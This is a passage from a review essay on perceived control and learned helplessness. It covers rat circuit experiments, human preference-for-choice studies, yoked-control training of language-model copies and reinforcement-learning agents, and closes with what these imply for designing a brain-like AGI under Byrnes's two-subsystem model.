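The role of the dorsal raphe nucleus, the central part of the circuit, is almost untested in people. The nucleus is so small that it is hard to measure with a brain scanner, and neither of the two main imaging experiments examined it. Meier and colleagues cite one indirect test of serotonin's role, in which researchers lowered people's serotonin by depleting tryptophan, which the body uses to make it. This changed how control affected people's emotional response to noise, but the result does not show which serotonin neurons were responsible.

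The claim that control protects only when an animal uses its goal-directed system also rests on experiments in rats. In the human experiments, people learned which key to press by trial and error or from instructions, but the researchers did not test whether people later pressed it out of habit. Researchers could test this by disconnecting the key without warning and measuring how long people kept pressing. If the rat account holds in people, those who soon stop should have gained more protection than those who continue, even if both groups had ended the earlier shocks equally fast.

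## Is perceived control a separable part of the mind?

A rat with a silenced prefrontal cortex still learns to turn a wheel to end a shock, but it loses the protection that control normally gives. So at least one part of its response to control is removable. Which part matters, because people use "perceived control" for more than a subject's estimate of what its actions achieve. The phrase can cover five functions:

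1. **Estimating control:** working out how far outcomes depend on one's own actions.
2. **Suppressing passivity:** preventing the passivity and fear that otherwise follow prolonged stress.
3. **Carrying the expectation forward:** coping better with later events because of earlier control.
4. **Finding control rewarding:** wanting to have or use it, apart from anything else it brings.
5. **Resisting its loss:** acting to keep it or win it back.

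A drive for autonomy, meaning a motivation to direct oneself and resist direction by others, would consist mainly of the fourth and fifth. The experiments on the rat's prefrontal circuit mostly concern the first three.

### What separability means

A function is separable if one can remove or change it while the others keep working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) calls this dissociability. For example, some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but are otherwise normal. Separability differs from having a location of its own, which would require a limited set of circuits that do nothing else. It also differs from innateness, since an innate function develops on a largely fixed course without being learned.

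A separable function need not be innate. Brain damage can impair reading and little else, yet everyone who reads had to learn how. An innate trait may also be hard to separate from others. Having two lungs is innate, but the number of lungs depends on the mechanisms that make the body symmetrical, so evolution could hardly change that number alone. A separable function may also have no brain region of its own. For example, the prelimbic cells that project to the raphe nucleus are scattered among cells that project elsewhere.

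Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Selected Modules*, complain that researchers treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for another. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* proposes testing separability itself by looking for two manipulations, one that changes function A but not B, and another that changes B but not A. Finding only the first is weaker evidence, because B may just be harder to disrupt. For example, a mild sedative might impair someone's chess but not their walking because chess is more demanding.

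### Taking the first three functions apart

Suppressing passivity and providing lasting protection are the most clearly separable effects of control. Baratta and colleagues report that rats with blocked protein production in the prefrontal cortex still benefited from control at the time and lost only the later protection. Ketamine comes closest to the reverse case, lasting protection without any immediate benefit.

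It is harder to show that estimating control is separate from protection and successful escape, because the experiments with prefrontal drugs and with female rats did not measure how much control the rats thought they had. Those experiments show that protection is separate from successful escape, but only that it is probably separate from perceived control.

A cleaner experiment would silence only the prelimbic cells that project to the raphe nucleus while a male rat controls shock by turning a wheel, and then disconnect the wheel. If the rat soon stopped turning the wheel but later became passive, it would still have been able to estimate its control over the shock, but would have lost the protection against passivity that control normally provides.

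Removing the estimate of control would do more damage, because the circuit that seems to detect control also learns goal-directed actions. An animal without that circuit might keep its habits but lose flexibility. Baratta and colleagues illustrate this flexibility with overtaking, which requires a driver to keep adjusting to both cars' speeds and the space available. Simpler detectors like those in flies and fish would not restore it.

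### Paying to choose

Rats, pigeons, monkeys and people often prefer an option that leads to a further choice, even when it brings no greater reward. This might be because they are curious, want variety or hope to find something better. In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) tried to rule out these explanations.

On each turn, people first chose a "free" or a "forced" option. The free option let them pick either of two abstract pictures, while the forced option made them pick the one the computer marked. Each picture paid money with a fixed probability, which people had learned during training.

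In the first experiment, the better of the two free pictures paid as often as the forced one. The 58 participants took the free option 64 percent of the time. They preferred it even when the forced picture always paid and only one of the free pictures did, so choosing offered no advantage and risked error. In that condition, free choices paid 98.9 percent of the time and forced ones 100 percent.

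The second experiment, with 36 people, measured how much reward people would give up to choose for themselves. The better free picture gave a reward 75 percent of the time throughout, while the forced picture gave one more often in each successive block.

| How often the forced picture paid | How often people took the free option |
|---|---|
| 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 39% |

Munuera and colleagues estimated that people would be indifferent between the free and forced options if the forced picture paid 88 percent of the time, or 17 percent more often than the better free picture. So being able to choose was worth roughly 0.13 of a payment per turn. Participants' estimates of how often the pictures paid showed no bias towards the free ones, so they were probably not just mistaken about the odds.

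*The intrinsic value of choice* reports a similar result for delegation. People gave up money to make their own decisions, whether they stood to gain or lose, and they seemed aware of the cost. Overconfidence in their own ability did not explain this preference.

Munuera's third experiment bears most directly on whether perceived control is separable. Every picture paid 75 percent of the time, so people's choices didn't affect their chance of payment. The computer sometimes swapped the picture a person had picked for the other one. The contingency between picking a picture and getting it was 1 with no swaps and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 with swaps on 30 percent of turns.

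This large loss of control reduced the preference for the free option by only 5.4 percentage points, from 69 percent, and the drop could have been due to chance. The preference for choosing may therefore depend little on how much control a choice gives. But the swaps affected free and forced turns equally, and with 36 people the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People who had just taken the forced option were also less likely to return to the free one when swaps were common, which is one sign that control mattered.

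The free and forced options also differ in who makes the decision. Someone who has to pick the marked picture gets it as reliably as someone who picks freely. A yoked rat, by contrast, can choose whether to turn the wheel, but turning it achieves nothing. Munuera's participants were paying to make the decision themselves, whereas the rat experiments vary whether an animal's actions have any effect. A creature could care about making its own decisions without caring whether its actions have an effect, or the reverse.

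### Does one reward system explain it all?

Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* that perceived control develops from the opportunity to choose, the contingency between actions and outcomes, and the rate of reward. People find the prospect of choosing attractive, so they seek out situations where they can choose, and there they learn that their actions affect outcomes. Frequent rewards make them more alert and willing to act, and over time they come to expect control in general.

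Ly and colleagues propose that all three depend on dopamine and on circuits linking the prefrontal cortex with the striatum. They cite experiments in which the striatum became more active when people expected a choice, even if they could only lose money. In another study, people had a stronger preference for choosing when the options' likely outcomes differed more. This suggests that the preference depends partly on contingency, contrary to a simple reading of Munuera's third experiment.

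If the framework is right, it may be hard to remove the wish for control without affecting the estimate of it. But shared brain regions are weak evidence that two functions are inseparable. The striatum responds to many kinds of reward, and neighbouring cells can have different functions. Dopamine's effects also vary by brain region. In female rats, prolonged dopamine in the prelimbic cortex seems to prevent control over a stressor from protecting them, which suggests that more dopamine doesn't simply mean more perceived control.

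Models of learning pose a more serious challenge to a separate drive. Ly and colleagues cite one in which free choice strengthens the dopamine signal that follows a better-than-expected outcome, so choosing would become attractive through ordinary reward learning. Munuera's team found that a model that added a bonus to rewards from free choices best fit 33 of the 41 people who preferred choosing. For 16 of the 58 participants, the best model also gave weight to the worst possible outcome of a free choice, and these people chose less often as the consequences of a mistake got worse.

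In such a model, a programmer could set the bonus to zero and leave the rest of learning intact, so the preference for choice would be separable even though it worked through general learning. No one knows whether the brain has anything corresponding to this bonus, or whether it could be changed alone.

### Is there a need for control?

Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010) argue in *Born to Choose* that the desire for control is innate and that evolution favoured it because control helps animals survive. They distinguish this desire from the perception of control, which experience can change.

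Some of their evidence comes from animals that lose control. Rodents show strong stress responses when an experimenter just restrains them. Captive animals often pace or repeat other pointless movements, and do this less when they gain access to another part of their enclosure. But restraint also resembles being caught by a predator, and a larger enclosure offers space and novelty as well as choice. It would help to run a yoked comparison in which one animal could open the door to the extra area and another got the same access at the same times regardless of what it did.

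The evidence from infants is better controlled. Four-month-olds learned that something they did produced a reward, and became upset when the reward no longer depended on them, even though it kept coming. But they may have been reacting to a broken expectation of any kind. If infants were equally upset when a light stopped predicting a reward, we could learn little about control from this result. By four months, infants could also have learned that being effective usually brings good things.

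People do not always want to choose. Leotti and colleagues describe shoppers who were more likely to buy jam from a display of six kinds than from one of 24 or 30. In a survey of 823 people about healthcare, 95.6 percent said that having choices was extremely important, but only 30.3 percent said that making them was. The wish to have options may therefore differ from the wish to choose among them. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* reports that ineffective decision-makers give up freedom of choice to coercive leaders in return for economic security.

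These exceptions are compatible with a need for control, since people also put up with hunger when they have a good enough reason. But they suggest that the wish to choose depends partly on how well someone expects to choose, which links the fourth function to the first. Even if the need is innate, it may not be a separable part of the mind, just as the number of lungs a person has is innate but is not a separate part of the body.

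### Reactance

Psychologists study resistance to lost control mainly as reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. For example, someone told not to read a book may want to read it more. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, reactance theory assumes that people have an innate desire for autonomy. Experiments that apply the theory therefore assume this desire rather than test whether it exists as a separate drive.

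Reactance is also difficult to measure. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* describes an early view that researchers could only infer it from its effects. Later researchers treated it as a set of hostile thoughts, or as an emotion such as anger. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, measured reactance by averaging ratings of anger and negative thoughts about a health video. A separate scale measured whether people thought the message had threatened their freedom, for instance by trying to make a decision for them.

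A video can annoy people because it is wrong or badly made, so anger and negative thoughts alone do not show that they want autonomy. The separate scale helps, but people who already dislike a message may also be quicker to call it manipulative. To isolate reactance, researchers could give everyone the same advice and vary only whether they were free to ignore it.

Reactance may itself have several parts. In *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, the two kinds of restriction produced similar anger and similar intentions to resist, but heart rates differed between them. The researchers took this as a sign that people would put different amounts of effort into regaining their freedom, although they measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

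Differences between people offer another way to test separability. *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* describes reactance proneness, a lasting tendency to resist threats to one's freedom. If some people rarely feel reactance but judge their control as accurately as anyone else, resisting a loss of control would look separable from estimating control. The reverse, frequent reactance with poor judgment of control, is less likely because a person has to notice a threat to a freedom before resisting it.

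### Has anyone altered the circuit and measured the drive?

The experiments that established the rat's stress-buffering circuit measured things such as escape, fear, social behaviour and serotonin, but not whether rats prefer to choose or resist losing a choice. In 2019, Ly and colleagues still listed brain stimulation and drug studies of how these systems produce perceived control as future work.

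The closest evidence comes from the contest for the warm spot, where the advantage that control gave rats depended on the prelimbic cortex. But a rat might defend its warmth without any interest in deciding things for itself. Leotti and colleagues also cite a link in Alzheimer's disease between severe apathy and low activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. But Alzheimer's damages much of the brain, and apathy reduces interest in many things besides control.

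A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could let rats choose between a compartment with two levers and one with a single lever, where every lever delivered the same food. Rats that preferred two levers could then repeat the test with their raphe-projecting prelimbic cells silenced. To measure resistance to being overridden, researchers could let rats switch a lamp on and off, then reverse their choice and count how often they switched it back. A yoked group would show whether the rats disliked the override or only the change in light.

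The table gives the state of the evidence for each pair of functions.

| Pair of functions | Do they come apart? |
|---|---|
| Estimating control and suppressing passivity | Probably. Prefrontal drugs changed protection without changing actual control, but nobody measured the rats' estimates. |
| Estimating control and carrying it forward | Probably. Ketamine gave rats lasting protection without any experience of control. |
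| Suppressing passivity and carrying protection forward | Yes, in one direction. Blocking protein production prevented only the later protection. |
| Estimating control and finding it rewarding | Perhaps. The preference for choosing barely fell when people's choices had less effect. |
| Estimating control and resisting its loss | Unclear. Resistance seems to require some estimate, but an estimate may not require resistance. |
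| Suppressing passivity and finding control rewarding | No direct test in the rat circuit experiments. |
| Suppressing passivity and resisting loss of control | No direct test in rats. In zebrafish, some drugs reduced passivity without changing the earlier burst of effort. |
| Carrying protection forward and finding control rewarding | No direct test in the rat circuit experiments. |
| Carrying protection forward and resisting loss of control | Unclear. Earlier control made rats defend a warm spot harder, which is only loosely similar. |
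| Finding control rewarding and resisting its loss | Perhaps. Many people want to have choices but care less about making them. |

### The case for a module

An argument that perceived control is a module, a distinct and specialised part of the mind, would need four premises:

1. **Particular cells protect animals that have control.** The evidence for this is good in male rats, although the drugs that removed protection also affected other cells.
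2. **Removing the protection leaves other functions intact.** Wheel-turning survived, but perhaps only as a habit, so this does not show that goal-directed learning survived too.
3. **A part that one can remove in this way is a module.** This is true in the loose sense that Carruthers recommends, an "isolable functional sub-component", like one unit of a hi-fi system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's stricter sense also requires that a module have little access to information elsewhere in the mind.
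4. **The other functions of perceived control depend on this part.** There is almost no evidence for this premise, and without it the argument establishes only that the stress buffer is a module.

### The case against

The opposing argument starts from the way control gets into everything an animal learns:

1. **Estimating control is part of learning what actions do.** Experiments with food support this well, and the striatum experiments suggest that it holds for shock.
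2. **The same brain regions do other work.** They do, since the prelimbic cortex and its partners also help rats to earn food and win contests. But different cells within a region can still have separate functions.
3. **Wanting control and resisting its loss draw on general learning and knowledge.** This is plausible. To recognise that a message is manipulative, a person has to understand language, intentions and social rules. Fodor argued that a process which can draw on anything a person knows cannot be modular. Still, the reaction may be more specialised than the judgement that sets it off. It takes general knowledge to see that a letter brings bad news, but the fear that follows may depend on particular circuits.
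4. **So nobody could remove any part of perceived control without damaging general learning.** This does not follow, because the protection against passivity seems to be a part that one can remove.

Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, distinguishes capacities from mechanisms, which weakens both arguments. People can do many things, such as book flights online, that nobody thinks require a dedicated mechanism. In the same way, people's ability to want control and resist losing it does not show that they have a dedicated mechanism for either. But a capacity that arises from several mechanisms might still disappear if one of them changed, and the other mechanisms might be unaffected.

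The rat experiments therefore cannot substitute for experiments on autonomy. A rat might lose its protection against passivity and still prefer two levers to one, or keep the protection and have no interest in choosing. Even though the stress buffer is separable, a drive for autonomy could be either separable through some other mechanism or a product of reward learning that nobody can remove cleanly.

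## What happens when artificial learners are given or denied control?

Russell Church's objection arises because the two rats in a yoked pair differ before the experiment begins. Researchers can copy a computer program exactly, so two artificial learners can start out identical and differ only in whether they get control. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, ran the yoked experiment this way on a language model, a program trained to predict text. Copies that had controlled their rewards later learned a new task faster than copies that had received the same rewards without control. Other artificial agents have developed a passivity that looks like helplessness, but their designers had usually programmed much of the result.

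### The button game

The model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a text game in which it answered A or B twice, giving AA, AB, BA or BB. Schulz first trained it to answer BA in this game and AB in a second game, then made pairs of copies and trained each copy for 64 rounds of eight plays.

In each pair, the "contingent" copy received a reward 90 percent of the time after BA and 10 percent of the time after anything else, a contingency of 0.8. Its yoked partner received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. For both copies, answering B first carried a penalty of a fifth of a reward, which represented the effort of pressing a panel.

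After each round, the training algorithm adjusts a copy's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to make better-rewarded answers more likely. The copy's input does not include its rewards. Across eight pairs, the contingent copies answered BA in 4,039 of 4,096 plays and the yoked copies in only 634. The yoked copies gradually shifted towards AA, which avoided the penalty, much as the yoked dogs stopped pressing their panels.

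Schulz then kept only the weights and trained every copy on a new version of the game with different answer symbols, rewarding each of the four possible sequences in separate runs. Schulz measured how far each copy's expected reward, minus costs, rose above its starting level, averaged over 32 training steps. The contingent copies gained 4.02 points (hundredths of a reward) more than their yoked partners and were ahead in all eight pairs.

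Both kinds of copy performed about equally well after 16 steps, so control had affected how fast they learned but not their final performance. On the two sequences that repeat one answer, the contingent copies started slightly behind their partners, but after four steps they were about 10 and 12 percentage points more likely to produce the right sequence.

The advantage also appeared in eight other starting models (3.02 points) and in four versions of a model about three times as large (3.90 points). But when the new game rewarded the reverse of the practised sequence, the advantage in the eight other models was only 0.61 points and could have been zero. All the copies had kept practising that reversed sequence in the second game, which left less room for improvement. The weak result still matters because this was the target on which practice of BA was least likely to help.

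### A benefit of control, or harm from its absence?

To answer this, Schulz added reference copies, which correspond to the unshocked dogs. These copies did no reward learning and trained only on the second game, which all the other copies trained on too.

| Comparison | Difference in later gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |
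| Contingent minus yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |

The contingent copies learned faster than the reference copies, while the yoked copies were not clearly better or worse than the reference. The difference between the contingent and yoked copies therefore arose mainly because control helped. This resembles the revised theory of helplessness, in which the important learning happens in the animal that has control.

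The resemblance is otherwise limited. The dogs in the 1967 experiment showed the opposite pattern, with harm to the yoked group and no gain from control. The copies received no shocks and had no stress response or default passivity for control to suppress. Schulz concludes that the copies show a second effect of control, which is part of reward learning itself, and leaves open whether animals show it too.

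Some animal results suggest that control speeds up later learning as well as protecting against stress. Joseph Volpicelli's rats and the isolated spinal cords both learned better after controlling shock than after no shock. Female rats could help to separate the two benefits, because control does not protect them from passivity. If females that had ended shocks still learned a new task for food faster than unshocked females, the faster learning would not depend on the protection against stress.

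The penalty for answering B makes it less certain that lacking control did no harm. The yoked copies could not control their rewards, but they could control whether they received this penalty, which also applied in the new game. Learning to avoid it may have helped them in the new game and hidden some harm from the random rewards. Testing a yoked group without the penalty would show whether this happened.

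### Control or practice?

The contingent copies had practised one sequence almost exclusively, so practice might explain their advantage. Schulz tested this by training further copies on the answers the contingent copies had given, without the rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, while the contingent copies gained 3.81 points more. Practice alone could account for nearly nine tenths of the benefit.

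A second experiment removed the difference in practice between the copies. Schulz wrote the answers in advance, and both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order. In every round of eight plays, two had the answer BA and two earned a reward. The contingent copy's rewards always followed BA, while its partner's followed two plays picked without regard to the answers.

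In the later task, the copies had to give three answers in a row, each chosen from three options, and were trained directly on the correct sequence. Over the first eight training steps, the contingent copies' probability of giving that sequence rose by 8.67 points more than their partners', and they were ahead in all 16 pairs. They also began 2.92 points higher. The measure excludes this head start, which could still have made the later rise steeper.

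Neither copy chose its answers in this experiment. The contingent copy was like the helpless dogs that Seligman, Maier and Geer dragged across the shuttle box, in that something else produced the action but the outcome depended on that action.

The arithmetic of the training suggests a plain explanation for the result. The algorithm compares the reward for each play with the average reward for the other seven. A rewarded play scores 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, which makes its answer more likely. An unrewarded play scores 0 − 2/7 = −2/7, which makes its answer less likely. In the contingent copy, BA scores 6/7 every time. In its partner, BA earns a reward a quarter of the time, so its average score is:

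0.25 × 6/7 − 0.75 × 2/7 = 0

The contingent copy's 64 rounds of training thus pushed in one direction, while its partner's largely cancelled out. Perhaps any consistent training would speed up later learning, whether or not it involves rewards. Results from the copies that practised without rewards suggest this, and Schulz names it as an open question. An experiment could test this by changing the rewarded sequence every few rounds, so that rewards would still depend on the answers but training would no longer push in a single direction.

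Schulz traced the advantage in the first experiment to an effect of control on how readily further training changed the answers. A test of the answers themselves would not reveal this effect. For small changes to its weights, a network can be approximated by listing how much each weight affects each answer. A simulation built from these sensitivities predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points on the four sequences, and the actual advantages were 3.27 to 5.39. The predicted advantage almost vanished when Schulz gave both copies in a pair the starting model's sensitivities but let each keep its own starting answers.

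### How far the result reaches

These are small models playing toy games, and Schulz trained only part of each network. The copies already knew the rewarded rule when the experiment began. Random rewards did no harm over 64 rounds, but that is too short a test to show that a lack of control is harmless to a network. Other work has found that networks lose some of their ability to learn after long training on targets that keep changing, and helplessness in rats also takes long exposure.

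The choice of model may also matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised an earlier Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One suggested reason is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that even two versions of one OLMo-2 model responded differently to the same answers and random rewards. Schulz used only Qwen models, so yoked copies of another model might do worse than their reference copies.

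In most training, language models have partial control over their rewards, because the program or person grading their answers makes some mistakes. Schulz predicts that the less closely rewards depend on a model's answers, the more slowly it will learn later. Researchers could test this by reassigning a growing share of the rewards at random.

Experiments on language models raise a further problem, because the models are trained on text about human psychology. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, an audit of 43 studies, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) ask whether a model has acquired a state or is only continuing a familiar kind of text. To test a state produced by training, they propose comparing the trained model with a "told copy", which is given a description of the training but does not undergo it. If the told copy changes in the same way, the training may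 have added nothing beyond what a description could produce. Schulz's own experiment had no told copy, so Schulz and Scheuber rate its result as untested on this point.

Imitation seems a minor worry here, since texts about helplessness hardly describe how fast a network's answers change during training. It is a much greater worry when a model plays a person in a psychology experiment.

### Language agents in a noise experiment

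Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, gave 20 simulated students a text version of an experiment with loud noise. A language model, Llama-3-70B, generated each student's actions, and the team added different psychological modules to it. In the first stage, some students could stop ten bursts of noise by pressing a button, some had a button that did nothing, and some skipped the stage. All then faced 18 bursts that they could stop by turning a knob.

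| Version of the agent | Failures in the helpless group | Failures in the other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | No helpless group | 5–8% in all three groups |
| With emotion model | 55% | 7% and 4% |
| With self-reflection | 61% | 5% and 7% |
| With all modules | 53% | 11% and 7% |
| People | 50% | 13% and 11% |

Dong and colleagues' results label the helpless group as the one that could stop the noise, but their description of the human experiment implies that the labels are swapped. They attribute the helplessness to accumulated negative emotion. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an agent with the self-reflection module but no emotion model failed even more often.

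The team had programmed the emotions, their effect on mood and their influence on decisions. It had also specified that sadness and fear lower an agent's feeling of dominance, so a reduced sense of control after repeated failure was partly built in. The team did not program the failure rates, but Llama was probably trained on many accounts of learned helplessness. A module that prompts it to dwell on its feelings or its character may simply lead it to imitate those accounts, which would produce the close match with people.

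Schulz and Scheuber suggest checking such cases by asking other language models to predict the result from the same text. When they did this for an experiment in which GPT-4 seemed anxious after reading about trauma, three models from other developers predicted both the rise in its anxiety score and the fall after a relaxation exercise. If other models also predicted the failures in the noise experiment, those failures would not be evidence of a helpless state.

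### Passivity in agents that learn from reward

Agents that learn by trial and error, without reading any text, avoid this problem. Hu (2026), in *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors*, simulated agents that meet threats, prey and possible allies. "Learned helplessness" was one of the actions available to them, and an agent took it when it predicted that every other action would turn out too badly. Hu nevertheless describes their helplessness as emerging without being hardwired.

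Which agents took this option, and when, emerged during the runs. Among agents rewarded for dominance, helplessness averaged 15.2 percent under severe threats and never appeared under mild or moderate ones. Agents rewarded for helping others never became helpless. In another 1,000 runs with dominance-seeking agents under severe threats, helplessness averaged 20 percent in 704 runs and less than 1 percent in the other 296. The conditions were the same in every run, so chance differences in early experience must have separated the two groups of runs.

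Hu varied how severe the threats were, not how much control the agents had over them. These agents give up because every option looks bad, not because they find that every option has the same result. An agent that expects to lose 40 points by fighting and 30 by fleeing has some control over its losses, but it may still choose helplessness.

In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) produced seven disorder-like states by changing one reward, penalty or setting at a time. For "depression", agents received a penalty for each step forward. Healthy agents moved forward in 81 percent of their actions, while agents with a large enough penalty stopped moving altogether. For "anxiety", agents received a penalty when a threat was in view, and they stopped taking a risky route to a larger reward. Prasad treats the share of threats out of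 view as a measure of perceived control, but it contains no information about what the agent's actions achieve.

Prasad programmed the passivity and avoidance by penalizing movement and the risky route, but did not program their persistence. After Prasad removed the penalty for movement and continued training, the depressed agents moved forward in only 20 percent of their actions. Most anxious agents also kept to the safe route, so they never discovered that the risky one no longer carried a penalty. Rewarding the risky route did not help, because they never took it. Temporarily penalizing the safe route did help, and afterwards the agents chose the risky route 93 percent of the time. Dragging helpless dogs to safety may have worked in a similar way.

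In a control experiment close to a yoked comparison, Prasad shuffled the anxiety penalties among several runs of the game. Agents received penalties of the same size and frequency, but the penalties no longer depended on what the agent had in view, and the avoidance disappeared. Like Schulz's yoked copies, these agents showed no sign of harm from outcomes they could not control, although Prasad measured only their choice of route and their distance from threats, not later learning.

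A designer can also program a remedy for helplessness. In Shahid's *The Agency Circuit* (2026), a module measures an agent's passivity and forces a small preset action when the measure passes a threshold. The agent escaped from a trap faster than standard learners did. But Schulz and Scheuber point out that Shahid compared it with agents of other designs, not with identical agents that had never been trapped, so the experiment does not show that the trap had made the standard learners helpless.

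### Control as training and control as motivation

In Schulz's experiments, the training gave the copies control by making rewards depend on their answers, and this sped up later learning. The copies did not need to estimate their control, expect to have it or want it. A learner can therefore benefit from control without perceiving or valuing it, and an animal that learns faster after having control has not necessarily come to believe that its actions are effective.

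Hu's and Prasad's agents were instead passive for motivational reasons, because the expected downsides of acting outweighed the rewards. Neither researcher had to take control away from an agent to make it passive. None of these learners became passive merely because its rewards or penalties stopped depending on its actions, which fits the view that the passivity of shocked rats needs a separate mechanism.

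No one has tested whether such learners come to prefer having control. A test could let Schulz's copies choose between two rooms that give rewards equally often, one where the reward depends on their answers and one where it does not. Reward alone would give them no reason to favour the first room. If contingent copies chose it more often than their yoked partners did, ordinary training would have produced something like a preference for control that nobody had programmed.

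## What would it mean to keep, alter or omit perceived control in a brain-like AGI?

Losing control did not by itself make learning programs passive, so a designer who wanted a brain-like AGI to have the rat's default passivity would probably have to add it. The designer may not have to add the ability to estimate control, because it seems to come with learning what actions do. Knowing which parts of the circuit are innate and which depend on learning would help show what a designer could keep, alter or omit.

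### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts in *Two subsystems* (2026), a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain and includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life and become useful through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions and drives that the genome specifies. It also sends the rewards and other signals that train the Learning Subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, squirrels and humans have similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts, while a human's brainstem rewards high social status.

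Mice innately run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which may be a bird. The genome can wire a brainstem detector for such shapes to the circuit for running. It cannot use the visual cortex as the detector, because each mouse's experience determines which cortical neurons represent birds. Learned ideas such as debt or popularity pose the same problem. To solve it, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict the Steering Subsystem's signals from activity in the Learning Subsystem. Adam Marblestone's essay in Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The brainstem has no concept of a colleague, but a Thought Assessor can connect the learned concept to an innate reaction, which the scientist feels as shame.

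Recent atlases of the mouse brain give this division some support. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised types of neuron, whereas the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat a few types. This pattern makes sense if innate reactions need specialised cells and general learning needs many copies of the same ones, but it does not show that the cortex starts without innate knowledge. The paper also credits Byrnes with inspiring its framework, so it is not independent support for his theory. Marblestone, who favours the theory, says its details are far from validated.

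In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes names opponents such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the cortex contains innate, specialised modules. If they are right, the prefrontal cortex might contain an innate control detector, which a designer could perhaps leave out.

A brain-like AGI would need a Steering Subsystem of its own, and Byrnes sorts the possible ingredients into three categories:

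| Category | Examples | Does Byrnes expect it in AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | Perhaps curiosity, and a drive to attend to people and language | Yes |
| B: everything else in the human version | Hunger, pain, awe, social instincts | Only if researchers learn how it works and persuade developers to include it |
| C: anything not found in humans | A drive to increase a bank balance | Yes, because developers will choose drives that suit their purposes |

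Byrnes puts social instincts in Category B because high-functioning sociopaths lack many of them but can still do science and carry out elaborate plans.

### Where the circuit fits

The prelimbic cortex and the dorsomedial striatum, which seem to estimate control, would belong to the Learning Subsystem. The dorsal raphe nucleus and the periaqueductal gray are in the brainstem, so the passive response would belong mainly to the Steering Subsystem. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* also lists serotonin among the Steering Subsystem's signals. These assignments to subsystems are inferred from the anatomy and are not Byrnes's claims.

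When a reader asked Byrnes why he had left out serotonin, the transmitter involved in default passivity, he replied that it has different roles in different parts of the brain, none of them particularly relevant to AGI alignment. He was not discussing control over stress. He may be right about serotonin even if default passivity matters, because a program could become passive under stress without any equivalent of serotonin.

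The proposed division makes sense as a design. Pain signals reach the brainstem, so the genome could link prolonged pain to passivity. But no genome could specify that turning a particular wheel stops a shock. The rat has to learn this, and what it learns has to reach the brainstem.

Byrnes describes a similar arrangement in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025). Young children are often afraid of unfamiliar adults. He suggests that the brainstem recognises any adult from simple cues and produces fear by default. If the adult stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the child's Thought Assessors learn to predict comfort. This prediction suppresses the fear at the next meeting. Byrnes offers the account as practice in using his model and doesn't insist that children work this way. Still, it shows how an innate reaction could depend on something learned, as passivity does in the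 rat.

The comparison also raises doubt that control has its own signal, because control makes relief more predictable. If the rat's brainstem responds to predicted relief, as the child's responds to predicted comfort, a designer may have no separate control signal to keep or omit.

The circuit also does not divide neatly between Byrnes's two subsystems. The amygdala, which contributes to the heightened fear after inescapable shock, belongs to his Learning Subsystem. In larval zebrafish, raphe neurons respond to whether a swim moves the scene, so a simple detector of control may be part of the Steering Subsystem. The lasting sensitivity of the rat's raphe neurons is less of a problem for this division, because Byrnes allows innate circuits to change with experience. He compares this to a video game that updates a player's health during play while its code stays the same.

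Copying or omitting the whole dorsal raphe nucleus would be crude, because it has more than one function. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* cites evidence that stimulating dopamine neurons there can produce the experience of social isolation in rodents. A designer would have to choose which of these functions to include.

### Which parts would an AGI have by default?

To plan, an AGI has to predict what will happen if it acts and what will happen if it doesn't. The difference between these predictions is the contingency, which is an estimate of how much control the AGI has. A designer who copied the Learning Subsystem would therefore get this estimate too, whatever they put in the Steering Subsystem.

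Default passivity looks like a Category B ingredient. Rats escaped normally after researchers destroyed their dorsal raphe nucleus, which is a rough parallel to Byrnes's argument about sociopaths. But escaping from a shuttle box is a poor test of general intelligence. The rats had also grown up with the nucleus intact, so the experiment does not show that an animal could learn about the world without it.

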